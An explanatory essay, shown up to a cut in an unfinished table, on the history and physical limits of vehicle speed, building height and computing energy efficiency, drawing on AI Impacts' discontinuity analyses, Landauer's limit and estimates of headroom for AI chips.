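An aircraft may be able to fly faster and still not be worth building. The classic attempt to measure this came from Giuseppe Gabrielli, an engineer at Fiat, and Theodore von Kármán, one of the leading aerodynamicists of the century. Gabrielli and von Karman (1950), in *What Price Speed?*, compared ships, trains, cars, aircraft, cyclists and even horses on a single scale:

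ε = P/(WV),

where P is the greatest power the vehicle can produce, W its total weight and V its top speed. The ratio is a kind of overall friction coefficient. A vehicle with ε = 0.08 needs a force equal to 8% of its weight to keep it moving, with the losses in its propellers or gears included. Two vehicles with the same ε do the same work to carry a ton for a mile, whatever their speeds.

For each type of vehicle, they collected published examples, including 85 commercial aircraft, and drew a curve through the ones that needed the least power at a given top speed. Ships needed the least power at low speeds, land vehicles at intermediate speeds, and aircraft above about 150 mph. Each type had a speed beyond which ε rose steeply. Merchant ships were already at that speed. Going 1% faster took them about 6% more power per ton, because a ship approaching the speed of its own waves uses a growing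 share of its power to make them.

The single vehicles all lay above a sloping line, so the lowest ε achieved was roughly proportional to speed. The printed equation for the line is ε = 0.00175V, with V in miles per hour, but the constant appears to be ten times too large. At 320 mph it gives a minimum of 0.56, while the best airliners in the study had an ε of about 0.08. A constant of 0.000175 gives 0.056, which fits. On that line, doubling the speed doubles the work needed to carry a ton for a mile and quadruples the power needed per ton.

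This line describes the best vehicles of 1950, not a law of nature. Gabrielli and von Karman called their conclusions tentative and asked manufacturers to send them examples that fell below the curves. They used no classified material and had no published data on aircraft that flew level at supersonic speed. The line also applies only to single vehicles. American freight trains had ε of about 0.0025 at 60 mph, a quarter of the line's minimum. Another exception was a rocket that the engineer H. S. Tsien had designed on paper. It would have coasted and glided for 3,000 miles at an average of 4,500 mph with ε of about 0.2, compared with the line's minimum of almost 0.8. However, it would have carried very little for its weight, which ε does not take into account.

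The work needed to move a ton one mile also fell as aircraft became faster, from the DC-3 at about 200 mph to the Constellation and DC-6 at about 360 mph, because the later aircraft had better shapes and flew higher, in thinner air. Higher speed increases this work only when a type of vehicle nears its own limit.

They suggested that the strength of materials explained the line. A longer ship, for instance, could avoid the worst of the wave drag but would need a heavier hull to keep from breaking. They compared materials by √(σ/ρ), where σ is the stress that breaks a material and ρ is its density. This is the rim speed at which a thin spinning ring of the material flies apart, and the same ratio of strength to density limits a hanging wire. This speed was about 870 feet per second for structural steel, 1,320 for an aluminium alloy and 1,715 for a titanium alloy then under development. They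 expected affordable titanium to shift the whole line towards higher speeds. Titanium did make the SR-71 possible, although its resistance to heat mattered at least as much as its strength.

### Why the climb began and why it ended

By the late 1930s, the piston-engine speed record was barely rising, though orbital speed was still almost 40 times higher. Jet engines restarted progress, and the military paid for them. The Second World War and then the Cold War gave governments a reason to spend almost any amount on speed, since fighters needed it to catch bombers and bombers needed it to escape. By October 1941, Germany had secretly flown a rocket plane at 624 mph, 155 mph above the official record. After the war, air forces, navies and defence ministries backed nearly all the record-breaking aircraft.

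The same customers then lost interest in speed. Long-range missiles could deliver a warhead much faster than any bomber, and anti-aircraft missiles could reach aircraft that no fighter could catch. In 1961 President Kennedy cancelled plans to put the XB-70, an American Mach 3 bomber, into service, arguing that missiles had made it unnecessary. Speed remained useful for spy planes somewhat longer, but only 32 SR-71s were built, and by the late 1980s the aircraft's operating costs were under growing scrutiny, according to 19FortyFive.

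Airlines had less reason than air forces to pay for speed. The jet airliners of the late 1950s cruised at around Mach 0.8, just below the steep rise in drag, and airliners today still cruise at Mach 0.78–0.85. The one Western exception was Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and cruised at about Mach 2. The heating formula gives 118 °C at that speed, so its builders could use an aluminium alloy. But Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large subsonic jet. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, so Concorde flew mainly on ocean routes. Only the British and French national airlines bought it.

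Some of these conditions are changing. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic demonstrator, the XB-1, past Mach 1, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the overland ban. NASA's X-59, which is shaped to soften the boom to a thump, first flew that October. These projects are meant to make supersonic flight quieter and cheaper, at speeds well below the SR-71's.

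NASA has also shown interest in the upper end of the speed range. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Did NASA's Administrator Just Tease An SR-71 Blackbird Follow-On X-Plane?*, reported that in September 2026 the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, displayed a silhouette resembling the SR-71 and talked of getting "back in the business of flying high and fast again". D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026), in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*, found that NASA had quietly removed an SR-71 from outdoor display, where it had been since the type last flew in 1999. By early November NASA had promised to announce a new experimental aircraft, which Isaacman said was "not the one you're thinking about", according to Trevithick (2026), in *New X-Plane To Be Announced At Max Power Airshow*. He deflected a question about the missing SR-71.

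Flying an SR-71 again would require reviving its exotic supply chain, which Rogoway (2026), in *Lessons Learned From Getting An SR-71 In The Air Again*, argues might teach engineers more than the flights would. Nobody routinely makes its fuel, JP-7, any more, and an estimate from soon after 2001 put the cost of restoring one aircraft at $40–45 million, according to Centrum.cz's *SR-71 Blackbird může znovu létat*. The highest achievable speed can evidently fall when suppliers disappear. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?*, say that the airframe could exceed its known top speed with new engines. Even Mach 4 would be a small gain for half a century, only about a fifth faster than the 1976 record.

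### The missile that crossed an ocean

The series looks very different if it measures how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Until the 1950s, this was the speed of the fastest piloted vehicle with enough range, which in 1945 was the Lockheed Constellation at 288 knots (331 mph). In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at about 10,000 knots, which would cut a crossing of 3,000 nautical miles from ten hours to 18 minutes. AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity of about 500 years.

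The missile's speed is uncertain. AI Impacts thinks it averaged at least 5,000 knots, and at that speed the jump would be roughly 240 years. The jump would be less than 100 years only if the missile's horizontal speed were below 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow would come down within 300 km of its launch site. The size of the jump also depends on the scale used. The speed of the fastest crossing grew by about 4% a year between 1919 and 1945. Measured against that trend, and ignoring any records between 1945 and 1957, the R-7 was about 80 years early. This is much less than 500 years but still a very large jump, whereas the Fairey Delta 2's jump shrinks to between four and ten years.

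Orbital speed is a reasonable benchmark for both measures. In 1945 it was 29 times the official airspeed record and 53 times the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. Over the next three decades the airspeed record rose by a factor of 3.6 in many steps and then stopped, while payload speed rose by a factor of about 35, most of it in one step. The difference in headroom is too small to explain the difference in growth. The missile's designers did not need wings, a crew or a return journey. Their rocket spent most of the trip above the air, where there is almost no drag or heating, and the warhead had to survive only a short re-entry. Aircraft designers had to deal with drag and heating for the whole flight, and their main customer could now buy a missile instead.

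## Building height

The strength of a building's materials limits its height, because the lowest part has to hold up everything above it. Builders have always stayed well below this limit, and progress towards it has been very uneven. The record height rose elevenfold with Egypt's early pyramids, hardly changed for nearly four thousand years, and then rose about fivefold between 1884 and 2010.

There are two height records, one for structures and one for buildings. A *structure* is anything people put up, including monuments and radio masts, and a *building* is a structure with floors where people live or work. The two records have different histories because a tower without occupied floors needs neither lifts nor tenants.

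### The height at which a column crushes

A straight column with cross-section A, height h and density ρ weighs ρgAh, where g is the acceleration of gravity. All of this weight rests on the area A, so the pressure at the base is ρgh. The area cancels out, which means that a thicker column of the same height is no safer from crushing. The column fails when the pressure reaches the strength of the material, σ, at a height of

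h = σ/(ρg).

The limit for a hanging wire has the same form, but a wire's σ is its strength under tension, while a column's is its strength under compression. Stones vary a good deal, so the figures for them are only typical:

| Material | Strength (million newtons per m²) | Density (kg per m³) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limestone | 50 | 2,400 | 2.1 km |
| Structural steel | 250 | 7,850 | 3.2 km |
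| Granite | 150 | 2,700 | 5.7 km |

Granite beats steel because it is much lighter. The Progressive Policy Institute's *World's tallest buildings, 2600 BCE to present* puts the limit for stone buildings at little more than 500 feet (152 metres), on the grounds that the weight above would crack the walls and pillars. But a limestone column of that height uses only about 7% of the stone's strength. Real walls fail before the stone reaches its crushing limit, because mortar is weaker than stone, windows concentrate the load and the ground can sink unevenly.

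A slender column also buckles before it crushes. To stand 3.2 km high, a solid round steel column would have to be about 160 metres thick.

A column that widens towards its base can go higher. Suppose the designer gives every level just enough area to carry the weight above it. Moving down by a small distance dx adds a weight of ρgA dx, which needs an extra area of dA = ρgA dx/σ. The solution is

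A = A₀e^(x/H), with H = σ/(ρg),

where A₀ is the area at the top and x the distance below it. For steel, H is 3.2 km, so every 3.2 km of height multiplies the area by e, or about 2.7. This formula sets no maximum height, but the cost in land soon becomes absurd. A 10 km column needs a base over 20 times the area of its top, and a 100 km column with a top of one square metre needs a base the size of a continent. The 3.2 km limit for a straight steel column is therefore a convenient yardstick for headroom, not a strict ceiling.

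### Pyramids, spires and an iron tower

| Date | Structure | Height (metres) | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | 62.5 | about 9,000 |
| about 2610 BC | Meidum Pyramid, Egypt | 92 | about 1,000 |
| about 2550 BC | Great Pyramid, Egypt | 146.5 | – |
| 1311 | Lincoln Cathedral, England | about 160 | – |
| 1884 | Washington Monument, United States | 169 | 106 |
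| 1889 | Eiffel Tower, France | 300 | about 10,000 |
| 1931 | Empire State Building, United States | 381 | 19 |
| 1963 | KVLY-TV mast, United States | 629 | 20 |
| 2009 | Burj Khalifa, Dubai | 830 | – |

The last column comes from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, and a dash means no clear jump of more than ten years. The data are mostly from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts has not checked them thoroughly.

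In these data, the height of the tallest structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. The Egyptians then built five pyramids in about a century, each of which set a new record. The first, Djoser's, was nearly five times as tall as anything before it. The prehistoric data are surely incomplete, but even if someone had built a 30-metre structure shortly before Djoser's pyramid and it had left no trace, the pyramid would still have been almost 3,000 years ahead of the trend.

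Growth in height also sped up, from an average of about 0.01% a year to nearly 1% a year between Djoser's pyramid and the Great Pyramid. Grace regards this change in the growth rate as the more basic event, starting with the first pyramid. The faster growth did not last, and no structure was taller than the Great Pyramid until the spire of Lincoln Cathedral. None was more than a fifth taller until the Eiffel Tower.

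The Eiffel Tower's jump of 10,000 years is so large in part because this long standstill made the earlier trend almost flat. The jump is only 54 years when measured against the tallest structure *standing* at the time. Spires burned or fell down, so later churches could set new standing records while still shorter than Lincoln's spire had been. These extra records make the trend before 1889 much steeper, but they also produce jumps of their own. Rouen Cathedral counts as 307 years ahead of the trend in 1876, though at 151 metres it was only 3% taller than the Great Pyramid.

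Masts need very little material because steel cables anchored to the ground hold them upright. They held the height record for structures of all kinds from 1954 to 2008, so Burj Khalifa produced no notable jump in that record, but it was 32 years ahead among structures that stand without cables.

### Why offices stayed low

In 1890, a year after the Eiffel Tower opened, New York's tallest office building was the 94-metre World Building. No skyscraper was taller than the tower until the Chrysler Building in 1930, according to the World Economic Forum's *These are the world's tallest structures throughout history* (2019). For those four decades, engineers knew how to build much higher than any existing office block.

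| Date | Record skyscraper | Height (metres) | 3.2 km divided by height | Growth per year since previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | World Building, New York | 94 | 34 | – |
| 1908 | Singer Building, New York | 187 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 1913 | Woolworth Building, New York | 241 | 13 | 5.2% |
| 1931 | Empire State Building, New York | 381 | 8.4 | 2.6% |
| 1974 | Sears Tower, Chicago | 442 | 7.2 | 0.3% |
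| 2004 | Taipei 101, Taiwan | 508 | 6.3 | 0.5% |
| 2010 | Burj Khalifa, Dubai | 828 | 3.9 | 8.5% |

Walls were the first constraint on building height. In a traditional building they carry the floors, so each added storey needs thicker walls at the bottom, where space is most valuable. Chicago's 16-storey Monadnock Building of 1891 has walls about 1.8 metres thick at street level. A metal frame avoids this by carrying the load on thin columns. The American builder James Bogardus demonstrated a cast-iron frame in 1848, but it could support only seven or eight storeys, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. Steel frames with riveted joints, which could also resist wind, had appeared by the early 1890s.

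Tall frames were of little use without lifts, because tenants had to climb the stairs. The Concord Daily Tribune (1926), an American newspaper, recalled that the "skyscrapers" of fifty years earlier had four to six storeys, and that crude passenger lifts were tried in the first nine-storey building in 1870. It credited tall buildings to three inventions: the steel skeleton, the powered lift and a floor of hollow tiles. Barr (2024), an economist who studies skyscrapers, considers Chicago's Home Insurance Building of the 1880s one small step among many, and calls the usual story that it was the origin of the skyscraper a myth.

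Lifts then became a constraint. The 26 km limit for a hanging steel wire falls to 2.6 km, even with no load, if the designer uses only a tenth of the wire's strength for safety. Moving a long rope also takes energy, and lift makers came to treat about 500 metres as the practical limit for steel. Architects can avoid this limit with sky lobbies, where passengers change lifts. Since 2013 the Finnish company Kone has also offered a much lighter carbon-fibre rope.

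Lift shafts are a bigger problem than the ropes. Skyscraper Museum's *Economic Height* identifies the space they take up as by far the greatest cost of extra height. Suppose, for illustration, that each floor needs lift shafts equal to 0.5% of its area, and that these shafts run through every floor below. With 60 floors, they fill 30% of the ground floor and about 15% of the whole building. The 200th floor would add no usable space, because its shafts would take up as much space on the floors below as the new floor provided. Sky lobbies and double-deck lifts reduce this loss but don't eliminate it. University of Notre Dame's *Tall Buildings Artistically Considered* reports that about 70% of a skyscraper's space is usable, compared with more than 80% in low buildings.

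As a tower gets taller, the effects of wind grow faster than its weight. If a tower of fixed width doubles in height, its weight doubles, but a steady wind bends the base four times as hard and pushes the top sixteen times as far. Wind can also shed vortices from alternate sides of a tower, which rock it from side to side and can make people on the upper floors feel sick.

Engineers found cheaper ways to resist wind than adding steel. From the 1960s, Fazlur Khan and Leslie Robertson placed closely spaced columns around the outside of a building so that it acted as a stiff tube. The Empire State Building has 205 kg of steel per square metre of floor, while the taller Sears Tower has 161 kg, according to *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height*. Later designers shaped towers to break up the whirlpools of air around them. In wind-tunnel tests, a twist of 120 degrees and a strong taper cut the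 wind load on the Shanghai Tower by up to 24%, according to Centrum.cz's *Jeddah Tower roste ke kilometru výšky*.

### The most profitable height

Early critics of skyscrapers thought extra height could not be profitable. Barr (2019) quotes an estimate that a very tall building cost 60–75 cents per cubic foot, compared with 40–50 cents for a low one. But this comparison leaves out the cost of the land, which is the same however many floors are built on it.

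In 1930 the economist W. C. Clark and the architect J. L. Kingston published a full calculation based on their plans for eight office buildings, from 8 to 75 storeys, on a 200-by-405-foot plot near Grand Central Terminal in New York. At $200 a square foot, the land alone would have cost $16.2 million. The American Institute of Steel Construction paid for the study, and the steel industry stood to gain from a favourable answer.

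They measured the return as one year's rent minus running costs, divided by the total cost of the land and building. They assumed that tenants filled every office, as Barr and Ahlfeldt (2020), in *Data, Notes, and References for Blog Post*, point out. *Skyscrapers of 75 Storeys*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper in November 1929, gives Clark's own summary of the results:

| Storeys | Yearly return |
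|---|---|
| 8 | 4.22% |
| 63 | 10.25% |
| 130 | 0% |

The return for 75 storeys was 10.06%, only slightly below the peak. With land at $400 a square foot, 75 storeys became the best height.

To see why there is a peak, call the yearly income I, the cost of the land L and the cost of the building C. The return is

R = I/(L + C).

Adding a floor raises R if the floor's income divided by its cost is greater than R. The first few floors meet this condition easily because the land cost, L, is already paid. Higher floors cost more and add less space, so eventually a new floor's ratio falls below R and adding it lowers R. More expensive land lowers R at every height, so it is worth building more floors.

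The height that maximizes the rate of return is lower than the height that maximizes profit. If going from 63 to 75 storeys raised the total cost by a tenth, the extra floors would earn about 8% on their cost. That is well above the 5% that Clark and Kingston considered reasonable, so a developer with enough capital would have had reason to build past 63 storeys. Barr (2018) adds that the study covers only one very large plot in the middle of Manhattan, and that the boom of the late 1920s may have inflated the rents and land prices it used.

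The Empire State Building has 85 storeys of offices, with an observation floor and a mast on top. *The Economics of Record-Breaking Height* estimates that New York's record-breaking buildings of 1890–1931 had expected returns averaging 8%, with none below 5%. These estimates use rents that developers announced or that were typical at the time, because actual accounts rarely survive. Barr and Ahlfeldt think the Empire State Building was probably too tall even by the standards of 1929. Rents around Grand Central fell by about 60% in the Depression, and the building kept its height record for four decades.

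The 1930 study also estimated a physical limit of about 150 storeys, or two-fifths of a mile (640 metres). *Huge Skyscrapers*, another newspaper report from New Zealand, explains that the steel frame could have gone higher. The weight of the lift cables was thought to limit height, as was the speed of the lifts, because the human ear supposedly could not tolerate more than about 1,500 feet a minute (7.6 metres per second). Burj Khalifa has since passed both the height and the number of storeys. The observatory lifts planned for Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia will travel at 10 metres per second, according to Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Tower rises past half of Burj Khalifa’s height* (2026).

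### A mile in Chicago, a kilometre in Jeddah

In 1956 the architect Frank Lloyd Wright presented a design for a 528-storey tower in Chicago, one mile (1,609 metres) high. This is half the limit for a straight steel column. The columns would also have to carry the floors. If each square metre of floor weighs 800 kg with its walls and contents, storeys are four metres high, and the designer uses 60% of the steel's strength, the columns would fill only about 3% of the ground floor, even if the tower itself did not taper.

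This calculation leaves out wind, which would have been much harder to deal with. Lifts would have been harder too. At the invented rate of 0.5% per floor, 528 equal floors would need shafts with more than twice the area of the ground floor. Wright's tower tapered, and he proposed atomic-powered lifts with five cabins stacked in each, so he was clearly aware of the problem. But the tower, which nobody built, had four times the number of storeys at which Clark and Kingston's returns reached zero.

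Jeddah Tower will probably be the next building to set the height record. Builders started it in 2013, stopped in January 2018 during a dispute with a contractor and an anti-corruption campaign, and resumed in January 2025. El Cronista's *Construction resumes on the world’s tallest building* gives its planned height as at least 1,008 metres, but the exact figure is still secret. Kim (2026), in *Future world’s tallest building about to hit major construction milestone*, reports that it had reached 484 metres and its 121st floor at the end of October 2026. It was still below 500 metres at the start of December, according to TradeArabia's *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones* (2026). The engineers expect the structure to reach its full height in late 2028.

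If it does, the record will have grown by about 22% in 18 years, or 1.1% a year. That is far below the 8.5% a year between Taipei 101 and Burj Khalifa, and close to the average growth of 1.2% a year since 1890 in the height of the tallest skyscraper completed each year. Burj Khalifa would then look like a single jump rather than the start of an acceleration. AI Impacts estimates that, among buildings, the jump was equal to 90 years of progress at the previous rate. Assuming proportional growth, the figure is 118 years if the trend starts with the Empire State Building, but 27 if it starts with the World Building.

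### What set off the two bursts

Before the first pyramids, headroom fell from about 420 to 160, because the record rose from 5 to 13 metres while the strength of limestone stayed the same. The most likely causes of the burst in height that followed are political and practical. Egypt's kings wanted monumental tombs and could command enough workers and food to build them, and their builders learned to cut and stack stone in bulk. Djoser's pyramid began as a low, flat-topped tomb, which the builders enlarged in stages. After the Great Pyramid, headroom was still about 14, but later kings mostly built smaller pyramids.

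The second burst better supports the claim that headroom matters, because it followed a change of material. Steel's crushing limit is about 50% higher than limestone's but lower than good granite's, so crushing strength can hardly explain the burst. Steel also resists being pulled apart. Wind stretches one side of a tower as it squeezes the other, and masonry cracks easily when stretched. A ceiling that took wind into account would have risen when iron and steel became cheap, but nobody could have told from it when anyone would build that high. Bessemer's process for making cheap steel dates from 1856, more than thirty years before the Eiffel Tower, which was still built of wrought iron.

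For offices, the burst also depended on lifts and high rents. Barr (2020) attributes New York's height races mainly to rising land values and improving technology. Building taller was also getting cheaper. Barr estimates elsewhere that an extra floor added about 7% to costs in 1900–1920 and 3% in 1921–1931. AI Impacts places the Singer Building 383 years ahead of a long trend in building heights, but it was only about eight years ahead of the New York skyscrapers of the 1890s.

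Burj Khalifa made the largest jump among skyscrapers, at a time when the least headroom remained. It raised the record by 63% from the 2004 height, which was already about a sixth of the 3.2 km yardstick. Its engineers had stronger concrete and a new layout, in which three wings brace a central core. Its developer, Emaar, also owned the surrounding district, so it could profit when the tower raised nearby property prices. A view of the tower adds about 14% to the price of a home. The observation deck brings in $150–200 million a year, compared with a construction cost of about $1.5 billion.

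## Energy used per computation

Computers have been much further from their theoretical limits than engines, aircraft or buildings, and their energy efficiency has grown much faster and more steadily. Between 1946 and 2009, the number of computations a machine could do per unit of energy rose about a trillionfold. The pace slowed around 2000, when by one estimate the theoretical limit was still about a hundred million times higher than the efficiency achieved.

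### Landauer's limit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer asked how much heat a computer has to produce. He pictured a bit, the smallest unit of information, as a particle in one of two hollows separated by a hump, with the left hollow standing for 0 and the right for 1. If the particle's position were known, the machine could push it over the hump and recover the energy as it rolled down the other side. But a computer resets a bit the same way whatever its value, so the same push has to work from both hollows.

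Without friction, no single push can bring a particle to the same place from two different starting points. Frictionless motion can also run backwards, and the reversed push would have to send a particle from one starting point to two different places, which is impossible. A push that does this must therefore turn some energy into heat.

The minimum amount follows from entropy, which is k ln W for a system with W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Resetting an unknown bit reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this requires heat of at least

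E = kT ln 2.

At 300 K (27 °C) the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Landauer called this minimum energy negligible compared with the heat that the components of his day gave off.

A practical switch needs more energy than the limit, because random thermal motion causes errors. In Landauer's model, a switch that releases energy E as heat leaves the bit in the wrong state with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). For an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, E must be about 35kT, or 50 times the limit. Faster switching also releases more heat per switch.

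### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 if both of its input bits are 1, and otherwise 0. Three pairs of inputs give 0, so the inputs cannot be recovered from an output of 0. Landauer described a device that avoids this loss. It has three bits, p, q and r, and it flips r if p and q are both 1. If r starts at 0, it ends up as "p AND q", and using the device a second time restores the original bits.

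He thought that a whole computer of this kind would be useless. Every AND operation needs a fresh 0 and leaves behind unneeded bits, so a long program would fill the memory with them. Clearing them would produce the heat that the design was meant to avoid.

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how a computer can avoid erasing its leftover bits. Because the calculation itself produced these bits, they are not random. The computer can copy its answer into blank memory and then run the calculation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory. By 1991 Landauer, in *Information is Physical*, accepted that computing has no minimum energy use per step. Physicists in the 1950s had assumed that every logical step must dissipate about kT, and Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*,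 remarked of such estimates that "all of the first answers have been misleading". His own limit is a class ceiling, like Carnot's, and a reversible computer stays within it by erasing fewer bits.

Saving energy in this way also takes time. An ordinary chip stores a bit as electric charge. Charging a wire or transistor suddenly to a voltage V wastes ½CV² as heat, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), however well the circuit conducts. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t wastes only about

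(RC/t) × CV²,

where R is the resistance. Doubling t halves the waste. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. A resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum, can supply the gradual rise and then take most of the energy back.

Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of Vaire Computing, which designs reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy to a quarter. She must mean energy per second, since each operation wastes half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations per second. Two chips at half speed can then match one at full speed using half the power, but the buyer has to pay for both. Slowing the clock saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current for as long as an operation lasts.

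According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), reversible computation has no known lower limit on energy use in classical physics. AMD's 2012 Piledriver processors applied part of this idea by recycling energy in the circuit that distributes the clock signal, which cut that circuit's power use by up to 24% but the whole processor's by only about 5–10%.

### Six decades of doubling

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years up to 2009. It combined the speed of computers at full load with measurements of their power use, in a series that starts with ENIAC, an American vacuum-tube machine of 1946.

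Improvement later slowed, which that single trend line does not show. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (Koomey, 2016) reports that, in the same data, efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, and that AMD's figures for 2008–2016 fit this slower trend. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) reports a doubling time of 2.29 years for the most efficient supercomputers. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, and its *AI energy use* (updated 2026) still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year.

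| Period | Computers | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1958 | Vacuum-tube machines | 1.35 | 67% |
| 1975–2009 | Personal computers | 1.52 | 58% |
| 1946–2009 | All types | 1.57 | 56% |
| After 2000 | All types | 2.6 | 31% |
| 2008–2023 | Most efficient supercomputers | 2.29 | 35% |
| Up to 2024 | Leading AI chips | 2 | 40% |

The last three rows cover different machines and different kinds of computation, so they don't show that growth has recovered. All three rates are well below the earlier pace. DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* points out that efficiency grows 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every year and a half, but 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years.

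In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers using electrons for switching could become 10¹¹ times more efficient. Extending the 1.57-year trend back to ENIAC in 1946 gives a headroom of about 3 × 10¹⁸, so headroom shrank by a factor of about thirty million between 1946 and 1985. Yet personal computers improved almost as fast as vacuum-tube machines had. Early transistor computers improved more slowly than either, although they had far more headroom than personal computers.

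The series also contains no obvious discontinuity, even when transistors replaced tubes. Around 1960 the most efficient new computers did about 100 times as much computation per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Even if the first good transistor machine had beaten the best tube machine by that whole factor, it would have been only nine years ahead of the trend, because efficiency was already improving by 67% a year in the tube era. AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years.

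Computer makers achieved most of this improvement without mainly aiming to save electricity. Heat made vacuum tubes unreliable, so designers had reason to reduce power. Later they shrank transistors to make them cheaper, and smaller transistors also used less energy. Each generation of chips earned money that could pay for the next. The industry also treated Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, as a schedule to meet.

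### Why the pace slowed

Switching a transistor uses energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage. For decades engineers reduced transistors' dimensions and voltage together, which is called Dennard scaling. If both shrink by 30%, C falls by 30% and V² by about half, so each switch uses about two thirds less energy. The smaller transistors can switch faster, and a square centimetre of chip still gives off the same heat. If the voltage stays the same, each switch uses only 30% less energy, and packing in more transistors and running them faster doubles the heat per square centimetre.

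Typical chips ran on 5 volts in the 1980s and a little over 1 volt in the early 2000s. Voltages have since fallen only slowly, to about 0.7 volts. Koomey dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2000, and many engineers put it closer to 2005, when clock speeds also stopped rising quickly.

Leakage limits how far a chip's voltage can be lowered, because a transistor never turns off completely. At room temperature, lowering a transistor's control voltage by 60 millivolts reduces the leakage current at most tenfold. A chip that runs on a lower voltage therefore has to leak more or switch more slowly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keep leakage low and 0.3 drive enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would only about halve the switching energy. The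 60-millivolt figure comes from the same thermal motion as Landauer's limit, but it keeps the switching energy of ordinary transistors far above that limit.

Leakage proved easier to reduce than forecasters had expected. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and is rated at 700 watts. At the rate of older, flat transistors, they would leak 520 watts. A similar calculation for the fin-shaped transistors that spread in the 2010s gives about 0.01 watts. Fin-shaped transistors did not remove the 60-millivolt constraint, however. Chipmakers turned to multiple cores, and later to specialised chips that share control circuits among many arithmetic units, but DNV notes that multiple cores could not maintain the old growth rates.

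In 2000, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 10⁸, out of the 10¹¹ that Feynman had estimated. Koomey and colleagues argued in 2011 that "because of the large remaining potential for efficiency", faster improvement was possible if the industry made it a priority. Efficiency at full load did not improve faster. Its growth had already slowed by then, and none of the later data series returned to the earlier pace.

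The prediction did better for efficiency in typical use, which Koomey found improved faster than efficiency at full load between 2008 and 2016. Business servers typically approach full load only 5–15% of the time, so better idle and sleep modes can save a lot of electricity. Those savings came from wasting less power on idle machines and had little to do with the physical limit on each computation.

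### Two ceilings for today's chips

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note that also covers software and chip production, estimates how far chips could improve before reaching Landauer's limit. It counts floating-point operations, such as multiplying or adding two numbers:

1. At room temperature, one joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures.
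2. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases about 8 bits. Allowing for some intermediate steps brings this to 10.
3. One joule therefore pays for at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.
4. Current chips do about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves a headroom of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The starting point is approximate. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, which would make the headroom 7 orders of magnitude.

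The figure of 10 erasures is a bigger assumption. A standard 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and overwrites all of their outputs each time it is used. It could get down to 10 erasures only by undoing most of its intermediate steps reversibly. Forethought presents the result as the limit for non-reversible computing, but a chip that came close to it would need a good deal of reversible logic.

Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. They started from a 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors. With a tenth of these switching at a time, an operation needs at least 30 switches, and they allowed up to 3,000 for control circuits and other overheads. They put the energy of a reliable switch at between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. (They give Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but this hardly matters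 with ranges so wide.)

They then added the energy needed to charge the wires, which earlier estimates had tended to neglect. They inferred that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire to charge per transistor switched. At 0.7 volts, charging this much wire takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, over 8,000 times Landauer's limit. Longer connections take far more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, roughly four times as much as a 16-bit operation.

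Randomly sampling many values from the ranges for transistors and wires gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If the energy needed grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

At 8 bits, the CMOS ceiling is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 25,000 times lower than Forethought's. The gap has three sources:

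| | Forethought | Ho and colleagues, middle values | Ratio |
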